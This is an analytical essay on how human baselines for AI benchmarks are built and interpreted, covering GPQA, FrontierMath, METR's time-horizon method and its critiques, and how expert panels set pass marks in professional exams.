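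These figures are easy to mix up. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* credits a 69.7% baseline to the original paper, although that figure matches the score of the experts OpenAI recruited. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the 65% expert score from the full collection alongside the Diamond questions. A model scoring 67% could be above or below the experts, depending on which figure a reader used.

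The difference no longer affects the verdict on leading models. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. The UK AI Security Institute measured Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9% in December 2025. The two recent scores are well above the average specialist's, but how many specialists could match them depends on how widely their scores vary. Models may also have little room left to improve, since some of the questions probably contain mistakes.

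### The Virology Capabilities Test: a rank as well as an average

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses, and some of its questions include images. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. eWeek reports that they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialities.

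o3 scored about twice the expert average and outscored 94% of the virologists. Some experts therefore did at least as well as o3, which the average alone doesn't show. The 94% also implies that at least 16 virologists took part, because that result is impossible with fewer. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the expert average, with scores of about 38%, and developers have since reported that newer models far outscore the virologists.

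### The FrontierMath competition: two ways to adjust a baseline

About 40 people took part in Epoch AI's competition, in teams of four or five. They were a mix of outstanding undergraduates and subject experts, such as people with PhDs. They had four and a half hours and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and the other participants received $150 each.

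A strong undergraduate could solve seven of the questions, and the other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI chose questions that suited the participants' knowledge because it wanted to measure reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, where models already have a large advantage. The harder questions earned double points.

None of the teams had specialists in all four advanced fields, so their 19% average probably understates what a complete team could do. Counting a question as solved if any team solved it makes up for the missing expertise, but also gives people extra tries. Epoch AI's best estimate of the human baseline on these questions was between 20% and 30%.

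The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, 70% against 40%. Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this:

| | Competition questions | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| At least one team | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% |

The last row provides a check on the reweighting, because o4-mini-medium was also tested on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%. Its reweighted score is nearly double that, perhaps because the competition's easier questions were easier than most in their tiers. The human figures of 30% and 52% may therefore be much too high as well.

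By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the full benchmark, slightly more than the combined figure of 52% for the eight teams. Both figures count a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, so this comparison is fairer than one with the average team, though the models may have had many more attempts.

### When the experts also use AI

In two recent benchmarks whose tasks take hours or days, only a few people attempt each task, and they are allowed to work with an AI model.

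*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at designing AI experiments and interpreting their results. The 24 participants were researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The baseline for each of the eight tasks was the best of at least two human attempts. Participants first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review, then had up to 40 hours of GPU time. The median attempt took 67 hours of human work. Human attempts cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5.

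The people and the models described experiments in words, and a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code and ran the experiments for both groups. The agent was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. The people could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. The human baseline therefore measures people's judgement about experiments rather than their programming skill.

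A monitor program rejected unsuitable descriptions, mostly because they were too vague. It rejected 5.6 per human attempt and about 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. The rejection rate for humans was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of chip time than in the first 10, so people seem to have been learning how to write for the agent. Rejections used no chip time, which probably limited their effect on the results.

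The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = compute the human baseline needs / compute the model needs

Both amounts are for reaching the same score. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its final results were 1.14 times as good as the human baseline by the benchmark's measure. GPT-6 Astra had a multiplier of 1.60 (95% interval 0.77 to 3.02), but it may not have been ahead, because the interval extends below 1.

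This comparison favours the humans, because a model's result is its average over six attempts per task, while the human result is the best of about three experts' scores. The models' lead over the average expert would be larger. The intervals allow for a different choice of tasks and for variation between a model's attempts, but they treat the human baseline as fixed. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three varies between groups with an SD about three quarters that of individual scores, so a different group of experts could have changed the result noticeably.

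Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, asked people and models to build AI agents for businesses. The builder had to question a simulated client, explore the client's systems and produce an agent that worked on new data. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone in a harness, averaged over three successful builds:

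| Task | Two people, each with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The model beat the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks, but it beat the better person only on the slides task. Across all seven, it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the two people and 0.66 for the better attempt on each task. Counting only successful builds helped the model.

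Because the people were also using Opus 4.8, the gap between their results and the model's own shows roughly what a person added, apart from any effect of the different software. People seem to have helped partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the client's requirements, while Opus 4.8 alone drew out 59%. On slides, people using the model did worse on average than the model alone.

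Neither benchmark measures what people could do without AI. On AppSci-Bench, unaided people would probably have built much less in four hours. An employer whose staff already use AI may find the assisted baseline more useful, but it will go out of date when a better assistant appears. The same people could score higher with Opus 5, even if their own skills had not changed. Anyone reporting an assisted baseline therefore needs to state which model people used and what they could use it for.

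### What a small group of experts can show

A study with a few experts cannot establish that a model beats nearly all such experts, even if the model beats everyone in the study.

Let *q* be the share of experts in the wider population whom the model would beat. If a study draws *n* experts at random, the chance that the model beats them all is *q*^*n*. To find the lowest value of *q* that is reasonably consistent with this result, set that chance to 5% and solve:

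lower 95% bound on *q* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Experts tested, all beaten by the model | Share of such experts the model exceeds, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | at least 22% |
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 12 | at least 78% |
| 21 | at least 87% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

Beating all of three experts does not show that the model is better than the typical expert, because a model that beats only 37% of experts would still have a 5% chance of doing so. The lower bound on the share of experts the model beats also falls quickly if any expert does better than the model. With 12 experts, the bound is 78% if the model beats all of them and 66% if it beats 11.

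In Mercor's study, an example of the 12-expert case, Claude Opus 5 outscored all 12 accountants. This result supports the claim that the model would outscore at least 78% of similar accountants on the study's four tasks. Even that claim assumes Mercor drew the 12 at random from the accountants it wants to describe, but it hired people who were willing to take part. Mercor also has a commercial interest here, because it sells experts' labour and data to AI developers.

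The formula also works for the model's attempts. Barton reports that Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, we can be 95% confident that its chance of a perfect score is at least 86%. Both calculations apply only to these accounting tasks, which Mercor originally designed to defeat models. The tasks contain details that are easy to miss, and overlooking a single number could ruin a score. Mercor expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%.

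Larger groups are expensive when tasks are long. At *TasteVal*'s average cost, 12 attempts at each of its eight tasks would cost about $876,000. Reporting every individual score costs nothing and lets readers calculate the average, the best and the bound.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

The average expert is the natural comparison for a claim that a model can do a task as well as a typical professional. A claim that a model surpasses human ability needs a much stronger comparison, such as the best of many specialists with enough time and preparation. If a firm would normally give the task to a panel, the panel's joint answer is more relevant than any individual's. The set of questions that at least one expert solved shows which questions people can solve, but it may be larger than any single expert or panel could solve.

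The choice of comparison group can change when a model appears to reach human level. On Mercor's tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the average accountant's score of 37% in the spring of 2025. GPT-5 later reached about 69%, above the study's estimate for mid-level accountants but below the best person's score. Only more recent models beat everyone in the study.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, effectively treats the average as the default. Developers must briefly justify summarizing the human scores any other way, unless they report the same measure for the model. They could therefore compare the best of five people with the best of five model runs, but comparing one average person with the best of five runs would still be misleading.

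For some jobs, consistency matters more than the best attempt. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 51% chance of succeeding all three times. AppSci-Bench's headline score uses the stricter approach, taking the lowest score from three builds on each test case. The best result was 59.1%, from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The benchmark has no equivalent score for people, because each person would have to build the same agent three times without learning from the earlier attempts.

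## How reliable are human completion times as a measure of task difficulty?

Some evaluations measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses human times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. In March 2026, it put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. This is human working time, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

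Human times reliably distinguish a five-minute task from a five-hour one. They are much less reliable for tasks of eight hours or more, which now matter most for the leading models.

### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with about 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 were single steps lasting a few seconds, and the rest were day-long AI research problems from RE-Bench.

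METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. METR timed each attempt, discarded those that missed the task's target score, and used the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's length. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product, so one very slow attempt affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average. The geometric mean also predicted models' success better than the ordinary average did.

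People succeeded in 286 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so the success rate was either 51% or 63%. On the very short tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR used researchers' estimates instead of measured times. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best result they could, so METR rated every task at eight hours and based the success threshold on the scores people had reached by then.

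Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *β* is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve:

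horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 1. The curve then predicts a success rate of 33% on two-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

A model can consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

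### 50% and 80% horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizons). An employer who needs dependable work will care more about the 80% horizon, or one set at an even higher success rate.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 12 hours, about ten times its 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The shape of the fitted curve accounts for some of this gap. In a March 2026 note, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved. The curve has a single slope, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten it everywhere, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks.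 The suite had no tasks over 30 hours that could have corrected this.

Time horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. Epoch AI extrapolated the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and got a 99% horizon of less than a minute. In a January 2026 note, a main author of METR's original paper estimated that measuring a 99% horizon directly would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If even 2% of those tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

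### The longest tasks in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number rated at eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. These are probably the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, because METR had earlier classed RE-Bench's fixed eight hours as a measured time. If so, METR had not timed anyone from start to finish on any task it rated at eight hours or longer.

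METR's researchers estimated the other task lengths, sometimes with help from an expert or from trial runs. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes this process for one task. No baseliner completed it, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor recruited. Both were paid more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor is confident that both were honest, but points out that METR's data put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

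In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. That November it published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and that METR estimates some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite.

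### What the recorded times contain

METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic).

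In a separate experiment, Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories, the people who normally look after that code. Four jobs have times for both:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
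| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. The contractor's work on issue 8 also needed changes before METR could use it, so a complete fix would have taken longer.

The time a baseliner spends learning how to submit an answer is a practice effect, because they would need less of it on the next task. Time spent reading the instructions is not, because each task has different ones. Time spent looking up port forwarding reflects a difference in skill between people who use it every week and people who have half forgotten it, although practice would reduce that difference too.

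The maintainers' advantage came mostly from context, as they already knew where everything was in the code and the contractors had to find out. Skill also mattered, because some contractors did not know the project's tools and techniques.

The two groups' times differ by 64 to 93 minutes on every job, even though the ratios vary widely. This would fit contractors needing about an hour to learn their way around the code and then working at a reasonable pace. If so, they would take far less than five times as long as maintainers on a full day's work. This is only a possibility, because there were just four jobs and none took a maintainer more than 20 minutes. HCAST tasks also need less context than these jobs did.

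Whose completion time to use depends on the claim. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Models' results on the repository also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On Issue 11, for example, a maintainer took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the models failed in about 30 attempts. A model could therefore probably take over less of an experienced employee's day than its time horizon suggests.

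### What happens when failures are discarded

Suppose three people try a task. Two succeed, in two hours and eight hours, and the third gives up after eight. METR's method excludes the third person and takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. Their arithmetic mean is 5 hours.

The third attempt is also evidence that the task can take more than eight hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can take account of it. The simplest version, the exponential model, assumes that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already spent. Its estimate of the average time is the total time worked divided by the number of successes:

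(2 + 8 + 8) / 2 = 9 hours

Part of the increase from 4 to 9 hours comes from switching from a geometric mean to an arithmetic mean. An exponential model with an arithmetic mean of 9 hours has a geometric mean of about 5.1 hours. Counting the failure therefore raises the geometric mean from 4 to 5.1 hours and the arithmetic mean from 5 to 9 hours.

The exponential model would be wrong if the third person had no chance of finishing. Kwa and colleagues say this was often the case, because many baseliners lacked the expertise for a task or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. Those failures are weak evidence of how long the task takes someone who can do it. But discarding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

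In a hypothetical example from the HCAST contributor, people stop working on a task after eight hours. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would then have about the same average time for successful attempts as one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. About 78% of attempts would succeed on the first task and about 7% on the second, but METR does not use success rates to calculate task lengths.

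On METR's real data, the effect seems moderate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In its January note, METR estimates that using arithmetic means would increase task lengths by about 25%.

### Why people had a time horizon of only 1.5 hours

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the baseliners, as if people were another model. The baseliners' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

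Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is too low and warn against this comparison. METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, so its pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or abandon a difficult task for one where they expected to earn more. Models had no such incentive. The contractors also attempted tasks outside their expertise, which an employer would usually give to someone else.

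Failures also affect the human horizon but not the task lengths it is based on. If someone abandons a four-hour task after 20 minutes, the human horizon falls but the task's length stays at four hours.

Some of the failures probably reflected difficulty, and Kwa and colleagues accept that people and models may fail for the same reasons on some tasks, such as those that require guessing. Nobody has published a count of each kind of failure, so the human horizon could be well above 1.5 hours but below eight.

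### How much two timings of the same task differ

In a March note, METR measured the random error in task lengths by comparing different people's successful times on the same task. It found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's true length (the average time over many successful attempts). The average of three attempts is more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about 1.8. Researchers' estimates were within a factor of four 80% of the time, but METR could check them only on tasks that someone had completed, so estimates for harder tasks may be worse.

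Whether errors of this size matter depends on how much the tasks differ. Suppose tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that there are as many between one and two hours as between two and four. METR's error estimates then imply these reliabilities, where 1 would mean no random error:

| Range of task lengths | Average of three timed successes | Researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.96 | 0.81 |
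| 8 to 30 hours | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Even rough estimates of human completion time rank most tasks about correctly across the full range of task lengths, but they are almost useless for ranking tasks that take 8 to 30 hours.

Random error also makes the tasks with the longest measured times look longer than they are. This is regression to the mean again, since these tasks probably rank highest partly because their times were overestimated.

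METR tried two ways of allowing for error in its task lengths. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR regards the result as very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

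The choice of tasks alone often makes time-horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to just over 12.

### Do longer tasks get steadily harder for models?

Across the original suite, human completion time was a good guide to how difficult tasks were for models, although accurate timing alone does not guarantee this. The average success rate of all the models had a correlation of −0.91 with the logarithm of human time, meaning that longer tasks tended to have lower success rates. This correlation was stronger than the average correlation between one model's results and another's, which was 0.73.

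Task difficulty for AI models does not rise evenly with human completion time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve instead of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

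Time spent reading instructions may be part of the explanation. If reading takes up to three quarters of the time on a ten-minute task, a task with longer instructions can take longer without being harder.

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 complications from real work each task had, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Each complication lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the human completion time would predict. The tasks averaged 3.2 complications, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so models could succeed at it much less often than the human completion time suggests.

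### Witkin's critique and METR's answers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's baselines are so flawed that we can learn almost nothing from its results. His main objections concern who the baseliners were, how METR paid them, and how little they knew about the tasks. METR's notes of January and March 2026 deal with many of the same points without mentioning him.

METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mostly through its employees' professional networks, and only about three people completed a typical task. Witkin says this sample cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans". He is right, but METR's current description refers more narrowly to skilled professionals with little context. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners were more skilled than the average engineer, while the January note says the best engineers,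 such as those at AI companies, would have been faster.

METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin argues gave them an incentive to work slowly. METR also paid a bonus for success and a larger one for finishing faster than everyone else, but Witkin thinks the speed bonus was too unlikely to make much difference. Suppose someone earns $75 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Working an extra hour earns $75, but the speed bonus is worth $300, so slowing down increases expected earnings only if it reduces the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With three people on a task, each starts with about a one-in-three chance of winning it.

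A slow worker gives up time that could go to another paid task, and Kwa and colleagues say that contractors abandoned difficult tasks to move on. Hourly pay could still have made some people slower, but the scheme had opposing effects, and nobody has tested which was larger. Paying groups differently for the same tasks would show which.

Low familiarity is the best supported of these objections, and METR largely agrees with it. METR says on its results page that the times are probably too long for an expert, because professionals usually have much more context for their work. It defends using people with little context on the grounds that the models have little too. That makes the comparison fair, but Witkin is right that it weakens claims about replacing experienced staff. If a specialist could do a "five-hour" task in one hour, the longer figure would exaggerate how much of the specialist's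 work the model can do.

He also objects, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times, which he expects to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals became 14% wider, so random error adds little to the existing uncertainty. A systematic bias would be more serious, because adding tasks or attempts would not reduce it. ErnestScribbler calculated that a bias as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

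### Do errors in the baseline change the trend?

METR's main finding is that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR usually defends the baselines by arguing that errors in them would change the level of this trend but not its slope.

If every task length were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time of models' horizons would not change. For example, if all the task lengths were ten times too long, each model's horizon would be a tenth as long as estimated. At seven months per doubling, models would then reach any given horizon about 23 months later than estimated.

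Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be the same for short and long tasks. He expects specialists to save more time on long tasks, so that correcting the baselines would make the trend shallower. Other errors would have the opposite effect:

| Possible error | Effect on measured lengths | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on instructions and submission | Short tasks look too long | Steeper |
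| Discarding failed attempts | Long tasks look too short | Steeper |
| Stronger baseliners on harder tasks | Long tasks look too short | Steeper |
| Random error at the top of the range | Longest tasks look too long | Shallower |
| Exaggerated estimates | Longest tasks look too long | Shallower |
| Baseliners who are not specialists | Long tasks look too long, if Witkin is right | Shallower |

There is a little evidence against Witkin's prediction. METR repeated its analysis with SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems whose time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. The trend was steeper, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates understated how long contractors would take on the easiest problems. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not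 isolate the effect of knowing the code.

An error in the estimated times for the longest tasks affects the doubling time more when the trend covers a shorter period. Suppose Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is four times too long, because METR overestimated how long people need for its long tasks, and older models' horizons are correct. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was 2 seconds, so there were 13.2 doublings between the two models. Correcting the error removes two of them, which increases the doubling time by 18%. If the trend starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, there were only 6.5 doublings, and removing two increases the doubling time by 44%.

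That is a deliberately large error. METR's correction for random error in Opus 4.6's horizon removes about 0.65 of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly 9%. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time also changed by less than 10%. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

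The choice of tasks has had a larger effect than that. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Progress between early 2023 and the end of 2024 may also look faster than it was, because leading models' horizons rose from under 4 minutes to over 30, across Fithian's flat region, where longer tasks were not much harder.

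The long-run trend therefore seems fairly secure for tasks like METR's, but the apparent acceleration since 2024 is less so. The January note cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, that most of the long tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the acceleration. The HCAST contributor removed all the estimated tasks from the original analysis and found almost no change in the trend. But models at that time rarely solved such tasks, so their lengths had little influence on the result. They have much more influence on the estimate for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

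Timing more people on long tasks would be the obvious remedy. METR spent over $150,000 on baselines for the original paper, according to one of its researchers. At $100 an hour, three successful attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would cost about $94,000 if the tasks take 12 hours on average, and perhaps twice that if half of the attempts fail. Three successes on a single task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, would cost about $50,000.

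## How are pass marks set in human exams, and what does a model's pass show?

In many professional exams, a panel of experts sets the pass mark by imagining a candidate who is only just competent and judging how that person would do. Panels that judge the same questions can set pass marks more than 10 percentage points apart. A trainee doctor must also pass other checks before practising unsupervised, and a model that passes the exam has usually been through none of them.

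*Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods, cites the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a standard and a pass mark. The standard is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance on the scale of true scores, while the pass mark is a point on the scale of observed scores. A candidate can therefore wrongly pass or fail because the panel set the mark in the wrong place, or because chance moved the candidate's score across it.

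### Four ways to set a pass mark

Researchers have proposed more than 30 methods of setting a pass mark, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. The Angoff method is the most widely used. Experts in the subject read each question and estimate the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer it correctly. Experts who find this difficult can picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. The examiners average the experts' estimates for each question, then add up the averages to get the pass mark.

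Suppose the averages for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The pass mark is their sum, 3.4 out of 5, or 68%. Nobody can score 3.4, so the examiners have to round it. A candidate who exactly matches the judges' expectations has an 83% chance of scoring at least 3, but only a 48% chance of scoring at least 4. On an exam with hundreds of questions, rounding makes little difference.

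In the bookmark method, examiners use results from people who have taken the test to order the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge then marks the last question that a barely competent candidate would be expected to get right, usually with about a two-in-three chance. Examiners use a statistical model to calculate how able a candidate must be to have that chance on the marked question, and what someone of that ability would score on the whole test.

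A judge with the same beliefs about the five questions above would place the bookmark at the third, where the estimate is 0.7. A candidate with a two-in-three chance on that question is slightly weaker than the one the Angoff judges had in mind. Under the Rasch model, the simplest of the statistical models, this candidate would score 3.25 on average. This differs from 3.4 because a bookmark has to fall on a particular question, so the difference would nearly disappear on a long test.

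Practical exams often use the borderline group method, which bases the pass mark on examiners' judgments of real candidates. Medical students, for example, carry out a task at each of a series of stations. The examiner fills in a checklist and also gives an overall rating, such as "fail", "borderline" or "good". The pass mark for the station is the average checklist score of the candidates rated borderline. If five candidates are rated borderline and score 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16 out of 20, the pass mark is 13.

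A common variant, borderline regression, fits a line to all candidates' checklist scores and ratings, and sets the pass mark at the score where the line reaches "borderline". It uses more of the data, but *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, a review of South African practice, warns that it still needs a large number of candidates.

In the Hofstee method, judges state the lowest and highest pass marks they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. Suppose they accept pass marks from 50% to 70% and failure rates from 5% to 25%. The examiners draw a straight line on a graph from a pass mark of 50% with 25% failing to a pass mark of 70% with 5% failing. They then plot the percentage of candidates who would fail at each pass mark, and set the pass mark where this curve crosses the line. If 15% of candidates score below 60%, the pass mark is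 60%. A weaker group would face a lower pass mark, so the method is partly norm-referenced.

### How far methods and panels disagree

There is no "gold standard" for a pass mark, as *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* points out, so researchers cannot check which method is right. They can only compare the results. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, had the same six professors judge the same 250 questions by four methods. Besides Angoff, bookmark and Hofstee, they used the Ebel method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate a success rate for each category. The researchers then applied each mark to the 2,622 people who had taken the exam:

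| Method | Pass mark | Candidates who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Bookmark | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| Ebel | 62.2% | 20.3% |
| Hofstee | 62.0% | 20.3% |

The choice between Angoff and Hofstee would decide whether 438 people passed. When answering the Hofstee questions, the professors said that the mark should be no higher than 70%, but their own Angoff estimates came to 71.3%. Park and colleagues suggest that the Angoff mark stood out because the judges had not seen how candidates did on each question.

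Methods sometimes agree more closely. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* tested both on the written part of the Korean medical licensing exam, which has a fixed pass mark of 60%. The yes/no Angoff method, a simplified form of Angoff, gave about 62%, and Hofstee gave about 64%.

Different panels can disagree even when they use similar methods. Each British medical school decides who may graduate, and some of their exam questions come from a shared set. In *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools*, Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues compared the pass marks that schools set for these questions. The strictest school's mark was 14.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient school's in 2013–14, and 25 points higher a year later. The middle half of schools were within about 6 points of each other,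 but the schools' assessment leads had said that a gap of 4 points between the strictest and most lenient would matter.

Schools that were strict in one year tended to be strict in the next (a correlation of 0.57), so the differences were not just noise. The researchers could not explain them by the method used, the time allowed per question or when students took the exam.

*Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) found that nine schools set pass marks of 50% to 60% for the same 49 questions. The schools agreed much less about which individual questions a borderline student would find hard. The correlation between two schools' estimates ranged from −0.12 to 0.63, so some pairs had essentially no agreement.

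Judges' estimates also stayed too close to the middle. They expected borderline students to do better on hard questions, and worse on easy ones, than the results suggested. One panel estimated 50% for 39 of the 49 questions. These opposite errors partly cancel when examiners add up the estimates, which may be why the schools' total marks were closer than their estimates for single questions.

A panel's idea of a barely competent student may depend on the students its members teach. *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools* (Hope, Kluth and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 British schools whose students answered the same 41 questions. A pass mark of 72% would fail about 5% of students at the four highest-scoring schools, but 40% at the lowest-scoring one. A pass mark of 60% would fail about 5% at the four lowest-scoring schools and almost nobody at the highest-scoring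 ones. If panels adjust their pass marks until a familiar number of students fail, a mark meant to be criterion-referenced is partly norm-referenced.

A model that scored 68% on the Korean radiology exam would pass under three of the four methods and fail under the Angoff method. A reported pass therefore means little without the score and the pass mark, unless the score is high enough to pass under any reasonable mark.

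### Chance near the pass mark

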